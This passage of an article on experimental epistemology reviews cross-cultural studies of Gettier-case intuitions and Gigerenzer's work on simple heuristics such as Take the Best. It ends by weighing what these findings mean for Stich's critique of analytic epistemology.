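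Experimental philosophers have looked for such differences using the kind of story Edmund Gettier made famous in 1963. Suppose Paul's wife has not come home. He phones a hospital and learns that a woman with her name is a patient there, so he believes his wife is in a hospital. The patient is a stranger, but his wife happens to be in a different hospital. Paul's belief is true and he has good reason to hold it, but most philosophers deny that it is knowledge, because he is right only by luck.

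In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stich gave American university students a similar story. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so he thinks she drives an American car. He does not know that the Buick was stolen and that she replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. About 74 per cent of the 66 students of Western background said that Bob only believes, rather than knows, that Jill drives an American car. Only 43 per cent of the 23 students of East Asian background said so, as did 39 per cent of the 23 of South Asian background. Weinberg and his colleagues argued that if such intuitions vary with culture, philosophers should not build theories of knowledge on their own intuitions.

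In groups of 23, however, these percentages represent 10 and 9 people. If two of the East Asian students and three of the South Asian students had answered differently, most of each group would have agreed with the Western students. Other researchers soon failed to find the difference. John Turri presented one of the original stories in stages to 27 people in India, and 85 per cent of them denied that the character had knowledge. In 2015 Hamid Seyedsayamdost reported that he could not replicate the original results, and Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan found no cultural difference using the story about the Buick.

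In *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015), Machery, Stich and colleagues tested people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages, using the hospital story and one about a trip to Las Vegas. They left out participants who thought the characters' beliefs unjustified, which reduced the sample from 521 to 245. When participants could choose between saying that a character knew something and saying that he only felt he knew it, between 65 and 95 per cent in every country denied that he knew. But when asked simply whether the character knew, about two thirds of the Indian participants, who spoke Bengali, said yes. Machery and colleagues suspect that this is because the Bengali word for "know", *jáná*, can also mean something closer to "believe".

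They suggested that all people might share an innate "core folk epistemology", which treats knowledge as more than justified true belief. Some of the same researchers soon called that claim premature. In *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, Machery, Stich and colleagues (2017) pointed out that all four countries were large industrial societies and that many of the participants were students. They gave the hospital story to people at 24 sites, in 17 languages, and analyzed 2,230 answers. Where people lived still made a modest difference. On the fuller question, people in 11 countries were significantly more likely than people in France to deny that Paul knew, and a small group of Bedouins in Israel were less likely to. A rough measure of how much location, age, gender, personality and performance on a reasoning test together explained came to 0.12 for one question and 0.17 for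 the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Other stories may divide people more. Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey, in *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, compared characters who have real evidence with characters who have only apparent evidence. A woman has real evidence that there is a coin in a drawer if she sees a genuine coin there, even if someone later swaps it for another. She has only apparent evidence if she sees a convincing fake while a genuine coin lies hidden behind it. People are less willing to say that a character knows something when her evidence is only apparent. In three experiments, Gonnerman and colleagues found some signs that this effect is robust, but not all the results fit the idea that it is the same in India and the United States.

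The 2001 finding has therefore not held up. Most people in most of the places tested agree with philosophers about at least some Gettier stories, and the remaining differences are mostly ones of degree. But as Machery and colleagues acknowledge, this does not show that everyone has the same concept of knowledge. None of their 24 sites was in Africa, for example, and the survey could miss a difference like the one Hallen and Sodipo describe. If they are right, a Yoruba speaker would say that Paul does not know his wife is in the hospital, because he only heard it over the phone. An American would give the same answer, but because the hospital had the wrong woman. If Paul had been told about the right woman, the American would say that he knew and the Yoruba speaker would still say that he did not.

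### When a simple rule wins

The evidence that good reasoning varies with the environment is much stronger. Some of the best comes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, who study "ecological rationality", the fit between a way of reasoning and the setting where it is used. Suppose you have to say which of two German cities is larger. You might know whether each is a state capital, has a team in the top football league and has an express train stop. With a simple rule called Take the Best, you check these cues one at a time, starting with the one that has most often pointed to the right answer. As soon as a cue favors one city, you pick that city and ignore the remaining cues.

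In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, the standard statistical method, which gives each cue a weight and adds them all up. They also tested Dawes's rule, which counts the cues for and against and treats them all as equally important. They used 20 real data sets, on subjects including city populations, high-school dropout rates, house prices and fish fertility. They measured how well each method fitted data it had already used, and how well it predicted new cases after learning from half of the data.

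| Method | Average number of cues used | Correct when fitting (%) | Correct when predicting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the Best | 2.4 | 75 | 71 |
| Dawes's rule | 7.7 | 73 | 69 |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77 | 68 |

Regression fitted the known cases best but predicted the new ones worst, because any set of data contains accidents as well as real patterns. If a researcher has eight cues and only ten schools to learn from, she can adjust the eight weights until they match those schools almost perfectly, but many of the adjustments will reflect quirks of those schools and make her predictions about other schools less accurate. Take the Best has much less to adjust, so it picks up fewer accidents. With thousands of schools, the accidents would tend to cancel out and regression would do better.

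Neither stopping at the first cue nor adding up all the cues is better everywhere. The relative weights of the cues also matter. Suppose four cues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the first favors one city and the other three favor its rival, the totals are 8 and 7, so both methods give the same answer. If the weights are 3, 2, 2 and 1, the totals are 3 and 5, and stopping at the first cue gives the wrong city.

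In one experiment by Norenzayan and colleagues, East Asian participants made more mistakes than Americans because they classified imaginary animals by their resemblance to animals they remembered instead of following a rule. But many everyday rules are only roughly right, and earlier research had shown that relying on remembered examples can work better in such cases. Norenzayan and colleagues suggest that East Asians might then do better than Americans, though nobody had tested this.

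These results support Stich's claim that the best strategy can depend on the environment. A reliabilist can accept them all, however, because Czerlinski and her colleagues judged every method by how often it was right. They did not consider what people wanted the answers for, so their work doesn't show whether good reasoning also depends on people's goals. Nor does it support standard relativism. Norenzayan and colleagues, citing Stich's book, suggest that we should evaluate thinking by "the local standards of justification" as well as by the demands of the task, but their experiments bear only on the demands of the task. Stich himself would not judge anyone by local standards, since he thinks a person's own culture can have bad standards.

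### Whether Stich needs cultures to differ

Stich said his case against analytic epistemology rested on how arbitrary our concepts are. He was replying to Goldman, who thought it rested on differences between cultures. If Goldman had been right, later studies of Gettier stories would have badly weakened the case.

Goldman also suggested that if other languages do have different concepts of good reasoning, we could simply add them to our own. Stich agreed that we could learn to apply them, just as an anthropologist learns another people's terms for relatives. But he thought learning to apply a concept was very different from caring about it. He imagined a culture that values beliefs for agreeing with a venerated text. He said he could become expert at telling which beliefs agree with the text and still have no wish to hold them. When he had to decide how to think, he didn't much care what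 the Yoruba or modern Americans approved of.

The reply succeeds as a matter of logic. Even if surveys showed that everyone in the world agreed that Paul does not know where his wife is, we could still describe a concept slightly different from justification and ask why we should prefer ours.

But Stich also makes the empirical claim that we have our concepts largely through cultural and historical accident. If people at 24 sites, with very different histories, judge Paul's case in much the same way, culture is probably not the main source of that judgment. It may be innate, as Machery and colleagues suggested in 2015. An innate concept could still be arbitrary. Similarly, most peoples count in tens because humans have ten fingers, though nothing about numbers makes ten a better base than twelve.

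People might instead share the concept of knowledge because they all need to pick out good informants, as the philosopher Edward Craig proposed in 1990. Someone who is right only by luck is a poor person to ask next time, which would explain why people in so many places say that Paul doesn't know. Stich could accept this, because he never denied that our concepts might be useful. But he could then no longer say that the only special thing about the concept of knowledge is that we happen to use it. The surveys show that people largely agree about a few stories, but they don't show whether Craig's explanation is right.
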